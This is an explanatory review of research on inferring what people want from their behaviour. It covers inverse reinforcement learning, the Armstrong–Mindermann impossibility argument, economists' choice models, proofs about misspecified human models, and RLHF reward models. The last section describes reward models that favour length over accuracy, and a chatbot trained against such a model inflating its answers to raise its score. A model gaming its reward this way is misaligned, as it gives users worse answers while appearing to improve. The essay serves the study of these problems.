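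Experimenters who can design environments freely need few of them. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst situations by having the agent choose between pairs, with many pairs in a single experiment. For every other situation, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent accepts the gamble at a 70% chance of the best outcome but refuses it at 60%, the situation's value lies between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Halving the interval repeatedly makes the estimate as precise as the experimenter likes. About 21 experiments would fix the rewards of 100 situations to within 1% of the scale.

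Experimenters usually have much less freedom. When Amin and Singh simulated a 10 × 10 grid in which the most attractive square was worth 10, the best method that used only one environment still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Two environments may be enough under other assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that watching an agent under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities identifies its rewards up to a constant.

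These results also assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses. Amin and Singh's agent acts optimally in every maze, which means it knows where the walls are. If it had a false belief about the walls, the experimenter would wrongly attribute its detours to its preferences.

### A person and their exact opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer from the behaviour of someone whose rationality is unknown. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p (their term for a human model), which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees the policy π = p(R) and has to recover R and p from it.

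Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and can predict what the person would do in every situation. More observation would teach the observer nothing. Yet every reward function still fits the person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

A planner that ignores what the person wants may seem like a trick, but opposite wants can produce the same behaviour even when the planner uses them. Suppose Ana always chooses tea from a machine that sells tea and coffee. Perhaps tea is worth 1 to her, coffee is worth −1, and she picks the better drink. Or perhaps tea is worth −1, coffee is worth 1, and she picks the worse drink. Allowing for occasional slips makes no difference. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, the first Ana chooses tea with probability

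e² / (e² + e⁻²) = 0.98

The second Ana has β = −2 and gets the same figure, because the rule uses only the product of β and the value, and (−2) × (−1) = 2 × 1. Adding cocoa to the machine would not distinguish the two Anas, since their products would be equal for cocoa too. An assistant that relied on the wrong explanation would still bring her coffee every morning.

The second Ana is implausible as an account of a real person, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which both explanations are believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have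 judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. These two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and in both cases Alice acts sensibly given her beliefs.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice one could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but they say that interpreting her play this way already requires large assumptions about how people work. Looking inside her head would raise a similar problem. If Alice were a computer program, a line that estimated the odds from the cards would suggest that she wanted money, but only if the variable called "cards" really represented cards.

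### How much an ignorant assistant can lose

An AI system that knows nothing about a person's reward function can do very badly by it. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), who proved that for any policy π the system follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

In words, for some possible reward function, the system's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Ana's drinks show why the bound is half. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, the loss from serving a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that always serves tea risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever drink Ana prefers, and no strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

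The bound describes the worst case, not how likely it is. A system with good reason to think that most people enjoy what they choose could expect to do far better. But it is hard to say where that reason would come from, if not from behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle could rule out strange explanations like Ana's opposite if they were more complicated than the sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether they are, using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They construct three explanations that fit any behaviour but that nobody would accept.

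| What the explanation says about Ana | Reward function | Planner | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 for every action | Indifferent: produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | 1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Whatever she would do, including her mistakes |
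| She hates everything she does | −1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Never what she would do |

Any explanation that fits Ana's behaviour must contain her policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. The shortest program for an explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But a programmer who already has the policy can write each of the three explanations in the table with a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum possible length.

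Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer because it has to specify which of Ana's actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was, information the policy doesn't contain. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, an effect called anchoring. A full account of a person would have to specify the strength of this bias for chocolate and for wine, and explain why it differs. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit of program. An explanation only 20 bits longer than its rival would start out about a million times less probable, and no observation would change that ratio, since both fit the behaviour perfectly.

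Choosing the simpler explanation also can't distinguish Ana from her opposite, whose reward function and planner both have reversed signs. Reversing the signs takes only a short instruction, so the two explanations have almost the same length.

### How strong the argument is

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language invented so that the single character "0" stands for the true explanation of human behaviour, Occam's razor would work perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both, add only a few bits. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But simplicity would still not be enough on its own, because a language that makes the true explanation short would need a built-in theory of human psychology,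 which someone would have to supply.

A more serious weakness is that the true explanation is only conjectured to be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions in a survey. They also note that thinkers have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This evidence is suggestive, but there might be a short theory that nobody has found. If so, Occam's razor might no longer favour the three explanations in the table. It still wouldn't rule out Ana's opposite, because the argument from reversing the signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

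Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three explanations in the table. But an explanation that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the other half could still meet this requirement.

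The argument also allows every conceivable planner, including ones that no psychologist would consider. Restricting the planners removes much of the ambiguity. For example, assuming that β is positive, so that people choose better options more often than worse ones, rules out Ana's opposite. Skalse and colleagues' results for the Boltzmann rule show how much ambiguity a fully specified planner can remove. However, the behaviour itself does not imply any such restriction, and a restriction can be wrong. Separate proofs address how far a slightly wrong restriction misleads an observer. Assuming a positive β also does not distinguish the two versions of Alice, because both choose well given their beliefs.

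### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring motives also requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as acting rationally, that an observer can't deduce from behaviour. They connect the idea to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. Asking people does not avoid the need for such assumptions, because speaking is also behaviour, and a policy includes what a person would say in reply to any question. "I want tea" is evidence for wanting tea only if people usually say what they mean.

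People nevertheless routinely explain each other's behaviour, and their explanations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Developing this idea in a blog post, *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong suggests that humans have similar mental machinery for interpreting motives, which works fairly well on other humans because they are built alike. The same machinery also leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market. Weakening it would reduce those errors but cause more errors about people. He argues that intelligent aliens would probably misjudge human motives however much they knew about humans.

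One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that an alien could learn what "wanting to take a walk" means in the same way that people learn what a doorknob is, from a few examples and without any special mental module. Given enough labelled examples of different wants, the alien would form a general concept of wanting, with some unclear cases. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people place on an agent.

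As the commenter recognised, the proposal is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the labels add information that unlabelled behaviour lacks. The labels reflect the normative assumptions of the people who wrote them. The proposal is practical because people can label examples without being able to state those assumptions, but the system would also learn the labellers' mistakes. For example, if the people labelling essays judged the writers as Jones and Harris's readers did, the system would learn to do the same.

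Bayesian models of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, assume that people pursue their desires sensibly in the light of their beliefs. They then assign prior probabilities to those beliefs and desires. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Suppose shoppers misread a can 5% of the time. If an observer initially considers the two desires equally likely, the probability that Ben wants anchovies is 95%. If the observer has learned that Ben hates anchovies, and so gives that desire only a 1% chance, the probability is 16%. Ben's action is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior. de Font-Reaulx describes such models as progress on the problem, not a full solution.

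### How economists separate preferences from beliefs

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They infer people's preferences from sequences of choices, such as decisions to buy and sell cars, to predict how behaviour would change under a new policy. Rawat and Rust show that the standard version of this method and a common form of IRL use the same equations. They also set out the assumptions an observer needs to infer preferences from choices.

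The Boltzmann rule allows economists to turn the probability of each choice into a difference in value. If π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, then

log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

where Q is the total value of an action, including everything it leads to, measured in units of the random component. If someone picks one option 88% of the time and the other 12%, the difference is log(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. Economists usually explain the 12% by good reasons that the observer can't see, such as a change in mood or a special offer. Some IRL methods treat it as error. Both interpretations can lead to the same choice probabilities, so the choices alone don't show which is right.

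The observer must next separate the total value Q into what the person wants now, what they expect to happen and how much they care about the future. Suppose there are ten situations with two available actions in each. The person's behaviour then gives the observer ten choice probabilities, one for each situation, but there are 201 unknowns: 20 rewards, one discount factor and 180 numbers describing the person's beliefs. Each of the 20 combinations of situation and action could lead to any of the ten situations, and because those ten probabilities sum to one, nine are unknown for each combination. Economists reduce the number of unknowns with three assumptions.

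| Assumption | Unknowns it removes | Unknowns left |
|---|---|---|
| The person's beliefs match the real probabilities | 180 | 21 |
| The observer already knows the discount factor | 1 | 20 |
| The observer already knows the reward for one action in each situation | 10 | 10 |

Economists call the assumption about beliefs *rational expectations*. It lets them estimate a person's beliefs by recording what happens after each action. The assumption fails for the customer at the vending machine with swapped labels, and a method that relied on it would conclude that the customer wanted crisps. Rawat and Rust note that IRL methods that never explicitly model the environment still make this assumption implicitly.

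An observer who assumes a discount factor will not confuse impatience with a lack of interest in the goal. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that the observer can sometimes infer the discount factor from data, if rational expectations hold and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions.

The action whose reward the observer already knows is called an anchor. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang used quitting the story as the anchor and set its reward to zero. This kind of assumption is convenient, but Rawat and Rust stress that it is far from harmless. Ignoring the future for simplicity, suppose a reader continues 88% of the time, so that reading is worth 2 more than quitting. If quitting is set to 0, reading is worth 2. If quitting makes the reader feel guilty and is worth −1, reading is worth 1. Both versions fit every choice between reading and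 quitting. But if a friend suggests a film worth 1.5, which would relieve the reader of any guilt, the reader will usually stay with the book under the first version and choose the film under the second.

Without an anchor, an observer could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly and closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation that people want to do exactly what they do. Rawat and Rust show that it equals the true reward plus a shaping term. It will therefore reproduce the person's behaviour until the environment changes, as the commuter's reward for walking to the station did.

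For some purposes, matching behaviour is good enough. According to Rawat and Rust, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) worked for taxi routes in Shanghai because roads lead to predictable places and the aim was to match the routes drivers already took. They also cite proofs that some predictions about new policies are the same under every reward function that fits the data. But a good match does not show that a method has found what drivers want. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward function can absorb the effects of congestion, errors in the data and routes that were never available.

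Economists can also reverse the procedure by assuming what people want and inferring what they believe. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players, assuming that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they used the direction of each serve to infer how the server thought that direction would affect the chance of winning. The players did not serve optimally, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to distorted beliefs. This conclusion depends on the assumption about rewards, though that assumption is much safer in professional tennis than in most of life. If some players were also saving energy for later games, the method would record that wish as a false belief about where to serve.

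## Proofs about how far a slightly wrong model of the person leads the inference astray

Economists can infer what people want once they assume a discount factor, accurate beliefs and one known reward. No real person fits these assumptions exactly, so the practical question is whether an almost correct model of a person leads to an almost correct reward function. If it does, researchers can make inferences about motives more reliable by gradually improving their models; otherwise, a system could badly misjudge what someone wants even with an excellent model.

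Two groups have published proofs on this question. One concluded that better models of the person should lead to better inferences, and the other that tiny errors in the model can ruin the inferences.

### A quirk too small to notice

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) represent a reward function by one or more numbers, θ. Their system chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. They study how the error in θ depends on the error in that model.

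They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to the probability the model gives it, and averages it over the person's actions. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. If someone chooses tea 90% of the time, a model that predicts 88% has a divergence of 0.002, and one that predicts 50% has 0.37.

Their first theorem applies to any human model and any set of observed actions, provided that actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. However small a divergence from the model we allow, we can describe a hypothetical person whose behaviour stays within that limit in every situation but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest error possible.

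Hong and colleagues' example resembles a dial that runs from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 like low settings, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. The system sees one person choose exactly 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that everyone who likes low settings overrates a window around 1 that is a quadrillionth of the dial wide, and is a billion times more likely to choose a setting inside it than the model predicts. They still choose one less than once in a million tries, so the divergence is only about 0.00001. Yet choosing exactly 1 is now evidence that the person likes low settings, because people who like low settings are far more likely than anyone else to choose it.

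Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, for good reasons. The quirk has to occur exactly where the system happened to observe an action, and that action is one the person would almost never take.

### When a better model guarantees a better inference

Their second theorem is optimistic. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

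The average is taken over the situations the person actually encounters, and the expectation is taken over all the datasets their behaviour might produce. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

The condition means that a graph of the logarithm of an action's probability against θ must bend downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c, so it can't have two peaks or a flat stretch. Once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again at higher θ. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better.

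Hong and colleagues also found a simple case that violates the condition. In a small grid, moving up is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if θ is between 4 and 6. Someone who moves up may therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a slight error in the model could change the inference from one to the other.

The guarantee can be weak when c is small, even if the condition holds. Suppose a person chooses between two options by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, and θ is how much better the first option is. If the system considers values of θ from −1 to 1, then c is about 0.42 and, for a divergence of 0.002, the squared error is at most about 0.01. If the range is −3 to 3, c falls to about 0.01 and this limit rises to about 0.4. A person with θ near 3 chooses the first option almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their choices whether θ is 2.5 or 3.

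Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself when the person discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes. The limit is proportional to the error in the discount factor:

KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit on the divergence is 400. This is too loose to be useful, because a divergence of 400 would mean that the person's actions were typically about e^400 times more probable than the model predicted. So for patient people, evidence that small errors do little harm has to come from tests.

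### A grid with lava and a game of landing on the moon

The first tests used a simulated 8-by-4 grid. The demonstrator could go to a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The system was given all of the reward function except the value of the goal.

Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of a wrong move and took dangerous routes to the goal. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. A system that assumes neither fault would tend to mistake overconfidence for a stronger wish to reach the goal, and short-sightedness for a weaker one. In all three layouts that Hong and colleagues tried, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value, and larger ones increased the error less than proportionally.

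They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged the power of their thrusters and landed short of the pad, and others had not finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a simplified version, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players had trouble allowing for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. A system that assumed near-perfect play could mistake the crash site for the place where they wanted to land. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from near-perfect play to the imitation program, the error in the inferred location shrank. There was no sign that a small fault in the model caused a large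 error.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were narrow. Each had a single unknown number, so the system could misjudge the goal's value but could not infer an unrelated motive. The players came from the researchers' own laboratory and the wider AI group at their university. The improved models were also mixtures with more and more of the correct answer added, whereas psychologists refining a theory of behaviour may not approach the truth so directly.

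### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors leave the inferred reward function right for practical purposes, meaning that it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward function, or at least has the same best policies.

Getting the rationality parameter β wrong changes the size of the inferred rewards but not the preferences they imply. If a person's true β is 2 and the system assumes 4, it infers rewards that are half their true size.

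This result requires the person to have the same β in every situation, but someone might choose carefully at work and carelessly at home. A system that assumes one β for both can still find the best policy, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation. But it may rank the remaining policies wrongly. By contrast, a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error.

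Skalse and Abate also found that any error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions could prevent the exact match. Their next paper found that even a small error of this kind can make the inferred reward function substantially wrong, though they had expected it to stay nearly right.

### How to measure the distance between two sets of wants

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a measure of distance between reward functions to decide when an inferred one is nearly right. Straight-line distance between two lists of reward values can mislead, because it can be large when the reward functions are effectively equivalent and small when they differ in ways that matter.

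| One reward function | Another reward function | Ordinary distance | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea 1, coffee −1 | tea 100, coffee −100 | 140 | the same |
| tea 0.01, coffee −0.01 | tea −0.01, coffee 0.01 | 0.03 | opposite |

They used the STARC distance instead. This is half the ordinary distance between two reward functions after removing differences that don't affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, and scaling both functions to the same size. It is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, as in the two rows of the table. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small STARC distance guarantees that someone who optimises one function will not do badly by the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

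By this measure, no continuous human model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. A model is continuous if a slight change in what a person wants changes their behaviour only slightly, as under the Boltzmann rule. With β = 2, the first person in the second row of the table chooses tea 51% of the time, and the person with opposite wants chooses it 49%. A small error in the observed frequency or in the model is enough for one to be mistaken for the other.

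Skalse and Abate accept that few people may have rewards so close to zero. But excluding such reward functions does not solve the problem, because a person who values tea at 1000.01 and coffee at 999.99 has large rewards and the same tiny preference.

This result is less serious than it sounds. Someone who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee is barely worse off with the wrong one. The STARC distance counts the mistake as a complete reversal because it doesn't measure how strongly the person cares.

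### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

The result about discounting is more serious. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated function is. The proof covers all the standard human models and every environment where actions affect what happens next.

The cause is potential shaping, whose bonuses and deductions cancel out at only one discount factor. The commuter from the earlier example can either walk to the station and take a train, or take a bus straight to the office. Arriving by train is worth 10 to her, and arriving by bus is now worth 12. We can reshape her reward function with a potential of 1000 at the station. At a discount factor of 0.99, this adds 990 for walking there and subtracts 1000 for taking the train.

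| Discount factor | Train route, true rewards | Train route, reshaped rewards | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 990 + 0.99 × (10 − 1000) = 9.9 | 12 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 | 990 + 0.98 × (10 − 1000) = 19.8 | 12 |

A system that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can't tell the two reward functions apart, because both predict that she takes the bus, so it may learn the reshaped one. But if her real discount factor is 0.98, the reshaped function contains a false reward of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1000 = 10 for going through the station. An assistant that planned her journey with this function and her real discount factor would send her to the train.

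The shaping term adds 990 to her reward and subtracts 1000 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99 the two cancel out, and at 0.98 they give her a net gain of 10.

The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger the learned rewards for walking to a station have to be. With factors of 0.99 and 0.989, a false reward of 10 requires a potential of 10,000. A system that favoured small rewards would avoid the problem in this example. But real loans have the same structure, with a large benefit now and a slightly larger cost later, so designers can't assume that nobody's true rewards look like this. They also can't easily get the discount factor right, since published estimates for people vary widely, as Skalse and Abate point out.

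### A wrong idea of what actions do

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the effects of actions. They imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. Suppose the person dislikes moving straight right, which is worth −1, and likes either diagonal, which is worth 2. A step to the right is then worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average. If steps in other directions are worth less, the person keeps stepping right.

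An observer who doesn't know the floor is slippery thinks each step takes the person straight to the right. The observer therefore concludes that the person wants the one outcome the person dislikes. Here the observer holds the false belief, whereas in the vending machine example the customer did.

The error about the floor is large, but the proof also covers tiny errors. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and the person values them at 1000 and −1000. The action is worth 0 on average. An observer who thinks the better outcome has a 51% chance will value the action at 0.51 × 1000 − 0.49 × 1000 = 20. The inferred reward function can go badly wrong even if the observer is mistaken about only one action in one situation.

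### Why the two groups disagree

The two sets of theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude the reward functions that cause the problem. Adding a shaping term does not change the probability of any action at the assumed discount factor. If θ included the size of that term, changing the size would not change the log-probability, so c would be 0 and the theorem would give no guarantee.

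Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and made it because they saw ambiguity as a separate problem from errors in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. Their objection matters because the commuter example involves both ambiguity and an error in the human model. The data leave the size of the shaping term open, and the wrong discount factor turns that harmless ambiguity into a false motive.

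The groups also set different standards for success. Hong and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average error over many possible datasets. Skalse and Abate call a human model robust only if it works for every reward function a person might have. They acknowledge that a model could fail this test and still work for most people.

Their framework can also provide guarantees that hold with high probability. Suppose that 95% of people have reward functions of some simple kind, the system considers only that kind, and the human model is robust within it. The inferred reward function will then be close to the true one with at least 95% probability. For example, if people get a reward only from one particular step, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. People's wants are rarely that simple, and the guarantee does not cover anyone whose wants fall outside the chosen kind.

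The choice of distance also matters. Hong and colleagues measure the squared difference in θ, but they admit that a small change in θ can sometimes change the reward function a lot. This was not a problem in their tests, where θ was the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. For a reward function with thousands of parameters, ordinary distance can fail, as it did in the tea and coffee example.

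Which result applies therefore depends on how much designers already know. If they know the form of the reward function and need to estimate only one or two numbers, Hong and colleagues give good reason to expect better human models to produce better inferences. That isn't guaranteed when designers fit a flexible function to discover what someone wants. Skalse and Abate recommend that designers inspect the learned reward function and combine IRL with other sources of data.

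### People who change their minds as rewards get closer

The commuter discounts the future by a constant factor at each step. A person who discounts hyperbolically may not keep to their own plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefits give 30 one step after the exercise. The weight on a reward t steps away is again 1/(1 + t).

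Before buying, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict:

| Type of person | What they do |
|---|---|
| Naïve: does not foresee the change of mind | Buys the membership, then goes home |
| Sophisticated: foresees it | Never buys the membership |
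| Resolute: sticks to the original plan | Buys the membership and exercises |

All three have the same reward function. An observer who doesn't account for sophisticated people might conclude that someone who never joins a gym doesn't care about the benefits of exercise.

Knowing the person's type and exactly how they discount still does not solve the problem. Suppose we add 500 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 1000 from the reward for whatever the person does next. Someone who gives the next step half weight gains 500 − 1000/2 = 0, so all three types behave as before. Now suppose an assistant plans for the person's long-term interests, using a constant discount factor of 0.99. It recommends joining and exercising under the original rewards, where that plan is worth about 12.6, but recommends going home under the altered rewards, where the same plan is worth about −477.

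Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length whenever the person and the assistant give different weights to the next step. The proof assumes that the observer has a perfect model of the person, so the result concerns the limits of behaviour as evidence. The paper leaves open what happens if the observer also assumes the wrong kind of discounting.

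### People who are still learning

A person's behaviour can also change because they are getting better at a task or finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommendation system records which films they choose but not how much they enjoy them.

The paper first considers a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can track which option such a learner favours simply by always guessing that its latest choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the situation never changes, an observer who acts on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

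But the observer may learn nothing about the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike every other genre or enjoy them all equally. No method can estimate the rewards accurately in both cases, however long the observer watches. If thrillers became unavailable, the observer would not know whether to suggest a comedy or leave the person alone.

An observer can learn more from a person who applies the Boltzmann rule to estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. If the observer knows β, it can infer each option's reward from how often the person chose it, and the person's early mistakes gradually lose their influence. When the person's estimates improve at a typical rate, a hundred times as many choices reduce the observer's average error to roughly a tenth. The guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely chooses.

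These are proofs without experiments, and they assume the person keeps learning. A viewer who stopped exploring before trying a thriller would appear to dislike thrillers, and further observation would only strengthen that impression.

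## What a choice between two answers can and cannot reveal

Unlike a viewer who picks a thriller and then has to watch it, raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only say which of two answers they prefer. Their choices reveal less about their reasons than one might expect.

### Fitting scores to choices

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

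P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β absorbed into the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the usual design. A language model turns the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers, and one extra layer turns the list into a score. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average over all pairs of

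loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. If 80% of raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

The formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores, that they judge the same text the reward model receives, and that their choices deviate from those scores only through random error. Because the loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, two reward models that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if one responds to accuracy and the other to length.

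### How length can stand in for accuracy

Suppose raters care only about accuracy and always recognise the more accurate answer. Suppose also that the more accurate answer is longer in 80 of 100 pairs, perhaps because well-informed writers include more detail. Length is then a spurious feature. A scorer that uses only length predicts 80 of the 100 choices correctly, and it will do equally well on new pairs from the same source. But it is wrong on every pair in which the shorter answer is more accurate.

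Now compare it with a scorer that tries to judge accuracy but makes a random mistake on one pair in five.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Length scorer correct | Accuracy scorer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more accurate | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Shorter answer is more accurate | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| All pairs | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers they held out of the training data. Both scorers would get 80%, so the test can't show which one has learned the raters' reason.

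A scorer that judged accuracy perfectly would get 100%, and training would favour it if the reward model could learn to do this. But checking facts is harder than measuring length. Suppose the model identifies the more accurate answer only 75% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to both signals gives accuracy a weight of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and length a weight of 1.39. The longer answer therefore scores higher whenever the two signals conflict. This is the best prediction possible from those signals, so more data of the same kind would not change it. The harm comes when developers train a chatbot to raise the score, because the chatbot can make its answers longer without making them more accurate.

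Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other is longer, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher. On a standard set of test pairs, FsfairX picked the preferred answer 87% of the time overall, but Shinoda and colleagues also split the pairs by length. It was right on 95% of pairs when the preferred answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. The split reveals a weakness that the overall figure hides, although the second group of pairs may also have been harder for other reasons. (Audits have measured such biases in many reward models.)

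To separate the two explanations, developers need pairs of answers in which length and accuracy conflict, or pairs with the same content and different lengths. They can create these only if they already suspect that length affects the choices. Because it is hard to anticipate every spurious feature, Yang and colleagues propose a reward model that separates the causes of the rater's choice from the other information in an answer. The model became less sensitive to length. But its training method identifies causes by finding information that predicts choices, and length predicts choices very well in the example above. Asking raters for their reasons would supply information that the choices lack.

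### When raters want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, since developers normally pool everyone's choices. Others are the rater's mood, the day of the week and the instructions the rater was following.

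Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The raters make no mistakes, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by the average in the last column. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each candidate points for its place on each ballot. B therefore gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. If we set C's score to 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A. With these scores, the model predicts that people choose A over B only 42% of the time.

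None of the raters would rank the answers B, A, C, as the reward model does. That ranking also depends on which answers the developer happened to include. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B. One could still defend B as a compromise, because nobody ranks it last.

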